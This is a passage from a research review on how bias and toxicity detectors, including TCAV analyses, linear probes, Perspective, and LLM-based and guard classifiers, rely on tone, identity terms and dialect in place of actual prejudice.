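The model did well on additional tweets about sexism, most of which resembled its training data in source and style. It did much worse when the test included StereoSet and the hate-speech datasets about many groups. The score of 0.784 understates how poorly it did on the added texts, because about 68% of that collection still consists of the basic tweets. If the model did as well on those tweets as in its own test, the published scores imply that it classified only 57% of the added texts correctly. It would have found around 39% of the biased ones and wrongly flagged around 23% of the others. Labelling every added text as biased would have been correct for 53% of them. Under the same assumption, the model trained on the larger collection classified 78% of the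 added texts correctly.

So a classifier can do well on abusive tweets and be nearly useless on other text that researchers label biased. Tone may be one reason, since StereoSet contains prejudice without abuse. But the added texts also differ in how they were written. Crowd workers wrote the StereoSet sentences, while annotators developed the largest added dataset, about 40,000 texts, over four rounds to challenge hate-speech classifiers. Evans and colleagues report results by the type of group targeted rather than by source, which makes it harder to tell what went wrong.

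They had also planned to include the benevolent tweets from Jha and Mamidi, a useful source of prejudice expressed in a friendly tone. Only 2,411 of the 7,210 listed tweets were still on Twitter, and after duplicates were removed, only 631 remained, so they dropped the benevolent tweets and kept the hostile ones.

Pujari and colleagues suggest being more selective about which examples to borrow. They had only 2,221 labelled examples for detecting stereotypes, including flattering ones, so they drew more from datasets of hate speech, misogyny and other abuse. They trained a second program to choose which of these the classifier would train on, and rewarded it based on how well the classifier then detected stereotypes in a separate evaluation set. They report significant gains. The method could filter out examples that teach the classifier to detect hostility instead of stereotypes, but only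 if the evaluation set contains enough friendly stereotypes and hostile text without stereotypes. If most of the stereotypes in that set are hostile, the program will be rewarded for keeping the examples it should reject.

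## Tests of what trained classifiers respond to

Accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, but not which features of a text it relies on. Researchers can investigate this by changing one feature and seeing how the score changes, or by examining the numbers the classifier computes internally. Nejadgholi and colleagues used the second approach to study how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment. Negative tone raised some of its scores, as one would expect from the datasets. But when a sentence named a social group, the name sometimes affected the score more than the tone did.

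The classifier is a version of RoBERTa that Laura Hanu of the company Unitary released in 2020. Hanu trained it on about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, the archive also used for ToxicBias. It scores each text for toxicity and, separately, for subtypes such as insult and identity attack. To reduce false alarms on harmless sentences about social groups, Hanu also trained it to recognise which groups a comment mentions. Nejadgholi and colleagues chose it partly because of this extra training, to find out whether a model with improved test scores could still produce its answers in an unfair way.

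### How the test works

The method is called TCAV, for Testing Concept Activation Vectors. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted it to text in these steps:

1. They defined each level of sentiment with 100 short sentences of the form "They are [adjective]". The adjectives for "very negative" had scores between −1 and −0.75 in their word list, and four more sets covered negative, neutral, positive and very positive sentiment.
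2. They ran the sentences through the classifier and recorded its internal representation of each one, which is the list of numbers from which it computes its scores.
3. They averaged the representations of 50 randomly chosen sentences from a set. The average, v, is a concept vector. They made 100 such vectors for each concept.
4. They took 1,000 random tweets and calculated how a label's score would change if each tweet's representation moved very slightly in the direction of v.
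5. They counted the tweets for which the score would rise.

If r is the representation of tweet x, and h is the function that turns a representation into the label's score, the change in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(r) · v

The TCAV score is the share of tweets for which this is positive:

TCAV = (number of tweets with S(x) > 0) / (number of tweets)

Nejadgholi and colleagues averaged the TCAV score over the 100 vectors and compared the result with that of a control concept made from random tweets. A TCAV score of 0.87 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the label's score for 87% of tweets, but it does not measure the size of the rise.

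The random-tweet control scored 0 for every label. Most tweets are harmless, so a step towards the average tweet presumably makes any text look more harmless. A score of 0 is therefore normal for ordinary text and does not mean the classifier ignores the concept.

### Sentiment without a named group

The first experiment used only the "They are" sentences, along with a second control in which a swear word replaced the adjective.

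| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral to very positive | Swear word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Identity Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sexual Explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Very negative adjectives affected Toxicity and Insult about as consistently as swearing did. The milder result of 0.47 was less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across the 100 vectors, so it depended heavily on which 50 sentences were averaged.

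Nejadgholi and colleagues also measured the effect on complete texts. The classifier gave "I saw these people." a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01. When they added such sentences to random tweets, very negative sentences raised the probability by 0.22 on average and negative sentences by 0.12. Neutral and positive sentences changed it by at most 0.01.

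These averages are easier to interpret than TCAV scores, but they can hide differences within a set of sentences. Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed very negative and very positive sentences and found an average rise of 0.11, almost the same as for the negative set. The average would be about the same if half the sentences raised the probability by 0.22 and the other half had no effect. The TCAV score for the mixture was only 0.01, because its average vector did not represent any one level of sentiment.

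Identity Attack is the label closest to social bias, and Sahoo and colleagues used it to choose the comments in ToxicBias. Negative tone alone did not raise the Identity Attack score, which is correct because a sentence like "They are terrible" names no group.

### Sentiment about a named group

In the second experiment, Nejadgholi and colleagues replaced "They" with the names of seven groups from HateCheck, a hand-written test suite for hate-speech classifiers. They used "These people" and "These things" for comparison. These are the TCAV scores for Identity Attack:

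| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Immigrants | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
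| Disabled people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hostile sentences about six of the seven groups now raised the Identity Attack score for nearly every tweet. Praise for Muslims, gay people and Black people did too. The pattern was similar for the Toxicity label, where very positive sentences scored 0.93 for gay people, 0.92 for Black people and 0.57 for Muslims.

Naming disabled people, by contrast, made the classifier less responsive to hostility than naming nobody in particular. Even very negative sentences about them had no effect on Identity Attack, and they scored 0.41 for Toxicity, compared with 0.93 for sentences about "These people". Less negative sentences scored 0.01, compared with 0.83.

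The effect of naming a group also depended on the label. Sentences about gay people scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for Sexual Explicit whatever their tone, although "They are" sentences had scored 0. Insult scores still followed tone fairly closely. Nejadgholi and colleagues write that "Black people are wonderful" would make the classifier more likely to label a text an insult, but in their full results, very positive sentences about Black people scored 0 and positive ones scored 0.14. Positive sentences about other groups never scored above 0 for Insult.

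### How tone and identity terms combine

The classifier responded to both tone and the group's name, and for some groups the name outweighed the tone. It counted "Gay people are wonderful" as an identity attack but not "These people are terrible", and it scored hostility towards disabled people lower than hostility towards other groups. If it had simply equated negativity with attacks on groups, every row of the table above would have high scores on the left and low scores on the right.

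A classifier can reasonably give some weight to a group's name, because a comment can't attack a group without referring to it in some way, but the name alone shouldn't determine the score. Even for women, a neutral sentence scored 0.98 for Identity Attack, although positive sentences scored 0. Only the Toxicity and Insult scores for women followed the pattern Nejadgholi and colleagues would expect of an unbiased classifier, with high scores for hostile sentences and 0 for favourable ones. A bias detector with that pattern would probably still miss benevolent sexism, which sounds favourable.

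The results do not prove that the classifier handles sentiment differently for each group. A concept vector made from "Gay people are wonderful" contains the effects of both the name and the praise, and the TCAV score shows only whether their combined effect is positive. Simply adding the two effects could produce the same pattern. Suppose that every sentence starts at −2, the score for ordinary text. Very negative adjectives add 1 and praise subtracts 1. Naming women adds 2.5, naming gay people adds 4, and naming disabled people adds nothing.

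| Sentence | Sum | Expected TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| "These people are terrible" | −2 + 1 = −1 | Low |
| "Women are terrible" | −2 + 1 + 2.5 = 1.5 | High |
| "Women are wonderful" | −2 − 1 + 2.5 = −0.5 | Low |
| "Gay people are wonderful" | −2 − 1 + 4 = 1 | High |
| "Disabled people are terrible" | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 | Low |

These match the observed results for Identity Attack, even though tone counts equally for every group in the example. To tell this apart from a true interaction, researchers would have to compare the size of the change between hostile and friendly sentences across groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues report these sizes only for the "They are" sentences. It is also possible that praise about gay people consistently raises the Identity Attack score, but by too little to get a comment flagged.

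The differences between groups probably come from the training data. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend adding favourable sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and very negative ones about disabled people. This would address both errors, whereas adding calm text about every group might leave the classifier just as unresponsive to hostility towards disabled people.

The test covered only one model and one sentence pattern, and the model was trained on toxicity labels rather than social bias labels. The results are still strong evidence that tone is not the only shortcut a model can learn from this kind of data. Sahoo and colleagues' classifier flagged harmless sentences such as "Quran is a holy book", which suggests that models trained on ToxicBias can make a similar mistake with identity terms.

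### Similar tests on newer classifiers

The model that Nejadgholi and colleagues tested is now old, and no one appears to have repeated their sentiment test on a newer toxicity classifier or a bias detector. But researchers have studied newer systems without examining their internals, by editing texts and comparing the results.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. In one experiment, they replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of the corresponding dominant group. On a scale from 0 to 1, texts with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the edited versions. Names for Latino and Asian people made much less difference, and sometimes lowered the score. Changing the name generally had a larger effect in harmless text than in hateful text, possibly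 because hostile words had already pushed the score close to its maximum.

They also studied the services' mistakes using SHAP, a method that hides words in many combinations and estimates how much each contributed to the score. "Gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to false alarms. In hateful text that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had lowered the score. Two of the researchers then classified about 2,000 sampled mistakes by hand. Depending on the service, they attributed between 6% and 27% of false alarms to an identity term in a neutral sentence, and between 4% and 9% of the missed hate to positive words. Because they applied SHAP only to mistakes, they could not tell how often the same words had helped the services answer correctly.

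The services therefore seem to have wrongly treated group names as signs of hate and pleasant words as signs of harmlessness. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) still describes the first error as a common problem in toxicity classifiers.

Large language models show a different pattern. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models, all from Chinese developers, on sentences built from 421 HateCheck templates. They filled each template with the names of the same seven groups that Nejadgholi and colleagues had used, so only the name changed. They calculated each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates.

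The models Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed hostility towards women more often than the same hostility towards other groups, with excess errors on hateful sentences of 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Hy4 also had an excess error of 2.9 points for immigrants. There was no clear sign that any of the models missed hostility towards disabled people more often, which had been the most striking failure in the 2022 test.

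The sentences were otherwise identical, so tone cannot explain the gap for women. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech but not the same sentence about women, and its generated explanation described the second as personal dislike. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 got wrong for women. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce the gap for either model.

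The models made fewer errors on harmless sentences, and for the most part a group's name alone did not make them flag one. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, compared with 3.6% or less for other groups, but most of those errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests only for some groups. When the groups were compared on identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

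But the models sometimes mistook plain hostility for hate speech. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse that did not target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage." If the models had made their errors independently within each type of sentence, they would be expected to share only about three. Such errors were rare, since HateCheck has 3,728 sentences and every model scored above 0.95 on a measure that averages accuracy on hateful and non-hateful text.

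Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that language models treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among news comments that the original raters had considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

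Comments that say "you" might also be more argumentative, so Yue and Vance tested the word's effect by editing the pronouns. In one set of clearly non-toxic replies, changing "you" to "they" reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in a different set raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. Yue and Vance also tested apparently the same Unitary model that Nejadgholi and colleagues had studied, and it was less sensitive to "you" than any of the seven language models. A newer classifier can thus avoid an old shortcut but rely on a different one, which researchers would miss if they varied only tone and group names.

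### Probes for bias inside language models

Another way to look for bias detection inside a language model is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. If the probe can distinguish biased sentences from neutral ones, the activations must contain some information that separates them, but this result doesn't show what that information is.

In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, Dubey (2025) wrote 70 biased and 70 neutral sentences, ran them through the language model GPT-2 Large, and trained a probe on the activations at each layer. The AUC on held-out sentences was 0.959 at layer 5 and reached 1.000 at layer 16. Dubey concluded that the model represents bias simply enough for a linear classifier to detect it.

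The published examples suggest simpler explanations. "Women are too emotional to be CEOs" is biased, and "The engineer solved the problem efficiently" is neutral. The first sentence names a social group, makes a generalisation and has a negative tone, while the second reports a single favourable event. If the other sentences differed in similar ways, a probe could have reached a perfect AUC using any of these features. The test set was also small. The reported accuracies of 0.833, 0.857 and 0.976 correspond to 35, 36 and 41 correct labels out of 42.

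Dubey then subtracted the average activations for biased sentences from those for neutral ones and added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. If the difference represented bias, this should have made the output less prejudiced. The prompt "Men should always be the ones who" originally led to a continuation about men going out for a date. After the change, the continuation said that women "should always allow the men to start", which is hardly less stereotyped.

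Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, explain why a perfect probe score gives little information. Their probes predict which group a sentence names, not whether the sentence is prejudiced. They tested six language models on gender, race, religion and age, using matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and category, even though the distance between the two classes of activations, relative to the spread within them, ranged from about 8 to 40. Any such distance above 4 gives an AUC of more than 0.997, so the AUC could not show these differences.

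They also mixed matched sentences with sentences that named no group and had random labels. When only 30% of the sentences named a group, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Most of this drop was unavoidable. If α is the share of sentences that name a group, and the names are easy to detect, the best possible AUC is:

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

If we draw one sentence from each class, the probability that neither names a group is (1 − α)², and in that case the probe can only guess their order. Otherwise, the probe can use the name to order them correctly. The AUC is therefore 1 − (1 − α)² / 2, which for α = 0.3 is 1 − 0.49 / 2 = 0.755. So neither a low AUC on mixed text nor a high AUC on matched pairs proves whether a probe learned the right feature.

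Two further experiments tested directly for unwanted features. In the first, Hai and Li selected training sentences so that gender was correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a personality trait, then tested the probe on sentences without this correlation. When 30% of the sentences named a gender, AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615 at the strongest correlation, although results at intermediate strengths were erratic. When every sentence named a gender, the probe scored almost perfectly, so the effect did not show.

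The second experiment tested probes trained on gendered words on 160 sentences that mentioned occupations but not gender. The probes separated occupations stereotyped as male from those stereotyped as female with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. So even a probe that recognised gendered words perfectly also responded to stereotypes.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that a probe can score well without learning its intended concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe on an image classifier and collected images without a horse that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing one. They then trained a second probe to recognise those images, so its training data included no horses. On average, the second probes correctly classified 74% of test images for the original object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and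 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also relied on similar directions in the activations. Most of an ordinary probe's accuracy could therefore have come from things that tend to appear alongside the object.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why a probe might prefer such features. Training usually penalises large weights, and a feature that varies widely can separate the classes with a small weight. For the same effect on the result, the penalty is inversely proportional to the feature's variance, so a feature with a variance of 4 incurs a quarter of the penalty of one with a variance of 1. If tone varies more than prejudice in a model's activations, this would favour tone, though Dubey did not measure the variance of either.

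Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, removes this preference. In simulations where a misleading feature matched the label in 90% of training examples, Holstege and colleagues found that whitening greatly improved accuracy on data where the feature did not predict the label. Whitening would not help if every biased training sentence were hostile and every neutral one calm, because tone would still predict the label perfectly.

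Researchers could adapt the method of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues to bias. They would train a probe on biased and neutral text, collect unprejudiced texts that it wrongly flags, and train a second probe to recognise those texts. If the second probe did nearly as well as the first on a bias test, the test score would be weak evidence that either had learned to recognise prejudice. Reading the wrongly flagged texts would then help show whether they shared hostility, group names or something else.

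## Toxicity scores and language models used to detect bias in new text

Political scientists have used ready-made text classifiers to measure how civil public debate is. One convenient choice is Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Jigsaw trained on online comments. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested it on television news and found that its scores agreed only loosely with people's judgments.

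Incivility is different from social bias, since a presenter who calls a senator stupid is uncivil but may not be expressing prejudice about any group. The results still matter for bias detection because they show what kind of hostility a toxicity score can miss in unfamiliar text and which harmless words can raise the score.

### Perspective on television news

Hede and colleagues collected transcripts of *PBS NewsHour*, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and *Hannity* on Fox News from 17 days in February 2019. One person marked the speaking turns that seemed especially civil or uncivil. The researchers selected 219 excerpts of about 200 words, some containing these turns and others chosen at random. Two other people rated each excerpt on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated, without knowing why it was in the set. The average of their ratings is the excerpt's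 incivility score.

Across the excerpts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. The correlation between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.65 to 0.86. For whole transcripts, Hede and colleagues compared the number of turns a person had marked as uncivil with the number Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, and found a correlation of only 0.29.

| Programme | Human rating of excerpts (1 to 10) | Perspective score of excerpts (0 to 1) | Uncivil turns per show, by human count | Uncivil turns per show, by Perspective |
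|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

People considered PBS the most civil programme, while Perspective's scores ranked MSNBC as the most civil on both measures. Even the correlation of 0.51 may be too high. Nearly half the excerpts came from around uncivil turns, so they covered a wider range of incivility than a random sample would, which usually strengthens a correlation.

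Perspective did badly on MSNBC because it missed sarcasm. In one excerpt, a speaker jokes that the president will soon claim to have invented baseball, rap music and the summer holiday. People rated it 7.63 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.10. A Fox excerpt that calls journalists "psychos" who are "too stupid to listen" received 8.13 from people and 0.80 from Perspective. The tool detected name-calling but not ridicule, although people found both uncivil. Perspective might also miss backhanded compliments such as "You are so smart for a woman", because they lack an insulting word, but Hede and colleagues did not test any.

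### Ordinary words that raise the score

Perspective's high scores for PBS need another explanation. Hede and colleagues sampled 2,671 words from the programmes and put each into five harmless sentences, such as "They whispered WORD to themselves." They judged 65 of the words offensive and set them aside. Of the rest, 50 raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or more:

- 17 have to do with identity, including "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "women", "feminism" and "African-Americans".
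- 23 have to do with violence or sex, including "killed", "shooting" and "rape".
- The other ten include "garbage", "brain", "hypocrisy" and "Dick", which was always a person's name in these programmes.

Jigsaw had already modified Perspective to reduce false alarms from identity terms, and tested the result on sentences like "I am" followed by the name of a group. Hede and colleagues found the same problem when they tested Perspective with different sentences.

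Another 325 words never raised a score to 0.5 but scored higher on average than common words from low-scoring turns. Some have a negative tone, such as "illness", "painful", "crying" and "worse". Others name groups ("Black", "white", "Catholic", "Chinese") or are common in the news ("police", "president", "voters"). The list also contains "toddler", "she" and "you". Yue and Vance later found that "you" affects language models.

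Most of these effects could be small. The common words averaged 0.09, and a word needed an average of only about 0.11 to make the list. A difference of 0.02 would rarely get a comment flagged, but it is as large as the gap between PBS and MSNBC in Perspective's scores for the excerpts. A tool that is acceptable for finding the worst comments can therefore mislead researchers who average its scores to compare sources. Using average toxicity to compare prejudice on two websites would have the same problem, because a site with more reports about wars, crime or religion could have a higher average without being more prejudiced.

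Nearly half of the 65 offensive words scored below 0.5 in all five sentences, so Perspective was doing more than matching forbidden words. The lists reflect how Perspective worked in 2021 or earlier.

### Toxicity as a measure of sexism

Sexism is closer than incivility to what a bias detector is meant to detect. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (Liu, 2024) compared toxicity scores with a new stereotype score on 13,631 texts, 1,809 of them labeled "sexist".

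To create the score, two annotators read sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in groups of four and picked the most and least stereotypical in each group. Liu converted their choices into a score from −1 to 1 for each of 2,976 sentences, then trained BERT and two similar models to predict it. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' scores on sentences held back from training.

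Liu then plotted toxicity and stereotype scores for random samples of sexist and non-sexist texts. Toxicity scores did not separate the two groups well, which agrees with an earlier finding by Samory and colleagues, who built the dataset. The sexist texts tended to have higher stereotype scores than the non-sexist ones.

Liu reports no AUC or accuracy for either score, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The advantage may also be smallest for texts with low toxicity, where it would be most useful. Liu reports that the stereotype scores did not differ significantly among these texts. If that means sexist and harmless texts received similar scores, the stereotype score did little to identify politely worded sexism.

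A further test suggests that the stereotype score responds to tone. Liu applied it to film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of the SST-2 reviews that Tomar and colleagues used. With all three models, the average score was highest for very negative reviews and fell steadily as reviews became more positive. Liu concludes that people rely more on stereotypes when they criticise. But film reviews are mostly about films, and a simpler explanation is that the models partly learned to recognise negativity. Liu does not report the tone of the training sentences, which would help to test this explanation.

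Tone alone would not explain why the stereotype score separated sexist texts better than the toxicity score did, because toxicity scores also respond to tone. The models may have learned to recognise generalisations about a group, as a bias detector should. Or they may have reacted to any mention of women, if the sexist texts mention women more often. Liu could distinguish these explanations by comparing scores for sexist texts and for harmless texts that also mention women.

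### Errors on African American English

Dialect is another source of error. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The human labels were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably written in.

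If toxicity scorers misjudged African American English only because they associate it with negative tone, sentiment tools should make similar errors. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested three toxicity scorers and three sentiment tools on tweets, subtitles from YouTube film reviews, and interviews with Black and white Americans. They counted the expressions in each text that appeared in a dictionary of African American English, then estimated how the count affected the score after allowing for swearing, grammar and other features.

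The table shows how spelling affects the scores for one example, and where a higher count was associated with a significantly worse score. Higher scores are worse for the toxicity tools and VADER, while lower scores are worse for Flair and TextBlob.

| Tool | Type | "I can't forget you" | "Cant fuhgit you" | Texts with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Toxicity, trained model | 0.04 | 0.24 | Tweets, film reviews, interviews |
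| Detoxify | Toxicity, trained model | 0.03 | 0.76 | Tweets, interviews |
| Detoxify Unbiased | Toxicity, trained model | 0.02 | 0.53 | Film reviews, interviews |
| Flair | Sentiment, trained model | 1.00 | 0.91 | Interviews |
| VADER | Sentiment, word list and rules | 0 | 0 | Tweets, film reviews |
| TextBlob | Sentiment, word list and rules | 0 | 0 | None |

The two kinds of tool therefore share some errors, but the toxicity tools make them more consistently. Flair was affected only in the interviews. VADER was affected twice, though Resende and colleagues judge the word-list tools to be less biased overall. They suggest this is because the people who wrote the rules did not consider African American English, so many of its expressions have no effect on the score. Harmless expressions such as "fuhgit" then don't count against a text, but neither do insults missing from the word list. This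 doesn't make the tools more accurate, and Resende and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

Detoxify Unbiased, the Unitary model that Nejadgholi and colleagues examined, had extra training to reduce false alarms about social groups. It still gave "You're black" a toxicity score of 0.89 and "You're white" 0.25. TextBlob scored "You're black" at −0.17 and "You're white" at 0. The difference is small, but Founta and colleagues used TextBlob to select very negative tweets for their dataset, so the word "black" may have pushed some harmless tweets towards their cut-off.

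The dictionary count is a rough measure of dialect. Interviews with white speakers contained about 480 of the listed expressions each, compared with 434 for Black speakers, so many of the expressions must also be common in other varieties of English. The interview results are therefore hard to interpret as evidence about dialect.

Resende and colleagues also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but extremely different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score contained more of the listed expressions in 187 of 243 pairs, and fewer in 30. In the film reviews, it contained more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209, a much weaker pattern. These counts combine all six tools, so they can't show whether toxicity and sentiment tools made errors on the same sentences.

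### Language models on twelve merged datasets

Developers can also describe social bias to a large language model and ask it to find examples. This avoids training on hate-speech labels directly, but researchers still need labelled text to test the model. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 46,781 texts from twelve existing datasets. About 54% came from datasets of stereotypes, 33% from datasets of hateful or toxic text, and 13% from datasets that link gender with occupations.

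They merged the original labels by counting a text as biased if it targets people for any of nine characteristics, such as race, age or disability. A violent insult and a mild generalisation therefore get the same label. They instruct the models that stereotypes can attribute positive or negative traits. Their examples include "The woman is cooking" for gender bias and a comment that Arabs are rich for racial bias.

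The unbiased texts include some with a negative tone. In one, the writer complains that people "think every black person is a criminal". Majumdar and colleagues also treat reversed stereotypes as unbiased. A passage in which an atheist, rather than a Mormon, has several wives counts as unbiased because the usual stereotype is about Mormons. A model that labels the passage as biased against atheists is wrong by this standard, but its label would be defensible under a broader definition of bias.

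The next table shows results for some of the models. Majumdar and colleagues gave the prompted models either instructions alone or instructions with ten similar examples from the training data. They trained DeBERTa, a smaller model related to BERT, on thousands of texts from the same twelve datasets.

| Model | Method | F1 for biased texts | Unbiased texts flagged | Biased texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
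| Llama Guard 3 8B | Instructions | 0.69 | 18% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Instructions | 0.83 | 53% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ten examples | 0.89 | 56% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Ten examples | 0.87 | 55% | 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Ten examples | 0.87 | 78% | 2% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Training | 0.94 | 23% | 5% |

The high F1 scores of the prompted models are misleading. The published error rates imply that about 74% of the test texts were biased, so a program that flagged every text as biased would have an F1 of about 0.85. None of the four general-purpose models reached that score with instructions alone. With ten examples they did slightly better, but they still flagged more than half of the unbiased texts.

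Majumdar and colleagues do not report how many of these false alarms involved negative texts and how many involved pleasant ones, so it is unclear whether tone caused them. The models could also have flagged texts for naming groups, or classified reversed stereotypes differently from the labels. The instructions may also have contributed, because they included a rule, in capital letters, against choosing the unbiased category if any other applied.

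Llama Guard made the opposite kind of error. Meta built this model to screen the requests that people send to chatbots and the replies they receive. Its results on three of the datasets, CrowS-Pairs, SBIC and ImplicitHate, are easy to interpret because these contain only biased texts. Precision is therefore always 1, and the share of biased texts that the model found follows from its F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

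With ten examples, Llama Guard detected 67% of the offensive posts in SBIC and 68% of those in ImplicitHate, but only 34% of the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs. It detected almost none of the sentences that express bias about gender and occupation. Llama 3.1 70B detected 96%, 98% and 91% in the same three datasets. These results fit the idea that Llama Guard learned to recognise hostility instead of prejudice, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and Majumdar and colleagues used Llama Guard for a purpose it was not built for.

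DeBERTa did best, but its test texts came from the same twelve datasets as its training texts. Majumdar and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but a model could still learn the style of each source. CrowS-Pairs, SBIC and ImplicitHate supplied more than a quarter of the biased texts, and a model could classify every text from them correctly just by recognising its source. Some other sources seem to have been easy to learn too. GPT-2 XL, an old language model trained the same way, got a perfect F1 on both BEC-Pro, which covers occupations, and WinoQueer, which covers prejudice against LGBTQ people. When Evans and colleagues tested a trained classifier on sources it had not seen, its performance dropped sharply, and DeBERTa's might too.

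All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 rarely flagged a harmless sentence because of the group it named, though the test sentences were short and hand-written. Majumdar and colleagues used more varied texts, but they report no separate score for flattering stereotypes, so we can't tell from their results whether including positive traits in the instructions helped the models recognise prejudice in praise.

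### Harmless text that resembles hate

Sabadin and colleagues' test comes closer to separating wording from meaning. They argue that moderation systems judge a message by its vocabulary but should judge it by what it does. All three work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops the kind of system they recommend, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They did not test Tuteliq's products, and the models and test sentences are public, so other researchers can check the results.

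They took two kinds of sentence, harmless and hateful, from HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The harmless sentences share words with hate speech. Some quote hate to condemn it, and others contain swearing, reclaimed slurs or the names of social groups. The hateful sentences demean a group without using a slur, a swear word or an explicit insult. A system that relied on harsh words would tend to get both kinds wrong.

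These are the results for English. The AUC shows how well each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

The toxicity classifier ranked the sentences barely better than chance. It would do better on ordinary text, where harsh words and hate occur together more often, but it gave almost no help when one appeared without the other. A fifth system, a simple list of offensive words, did slightly worse than chance. It found some hateful sentences, but mostly because they contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms.

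The other three systems are language models trained to screen requests to chatbots, and they did much better. PolyGuard has the highest AUC even though it flagged most of the harmless sentences, so its scores help separate hateful sentences from harmless ones, but its cut-off is too low for this task. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but more missed hate. The larger version of Qwen3Guard missed less hate and raised fewer false alarms than the smaller one, so a difference in cut-off can't alone explain its advantage.

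The annotators who checked the English sentences did better than any of the systems, averaging 99% accuracy across the two kinds. This figure is somewhat inflated because HateCheck includes only sentences on which most annotators agreed. The smaller Qwen3Guard had particular trouble with quotations, flagging about 65% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. A bias detector with this weakness would often flag people who are objecting to prejudice.

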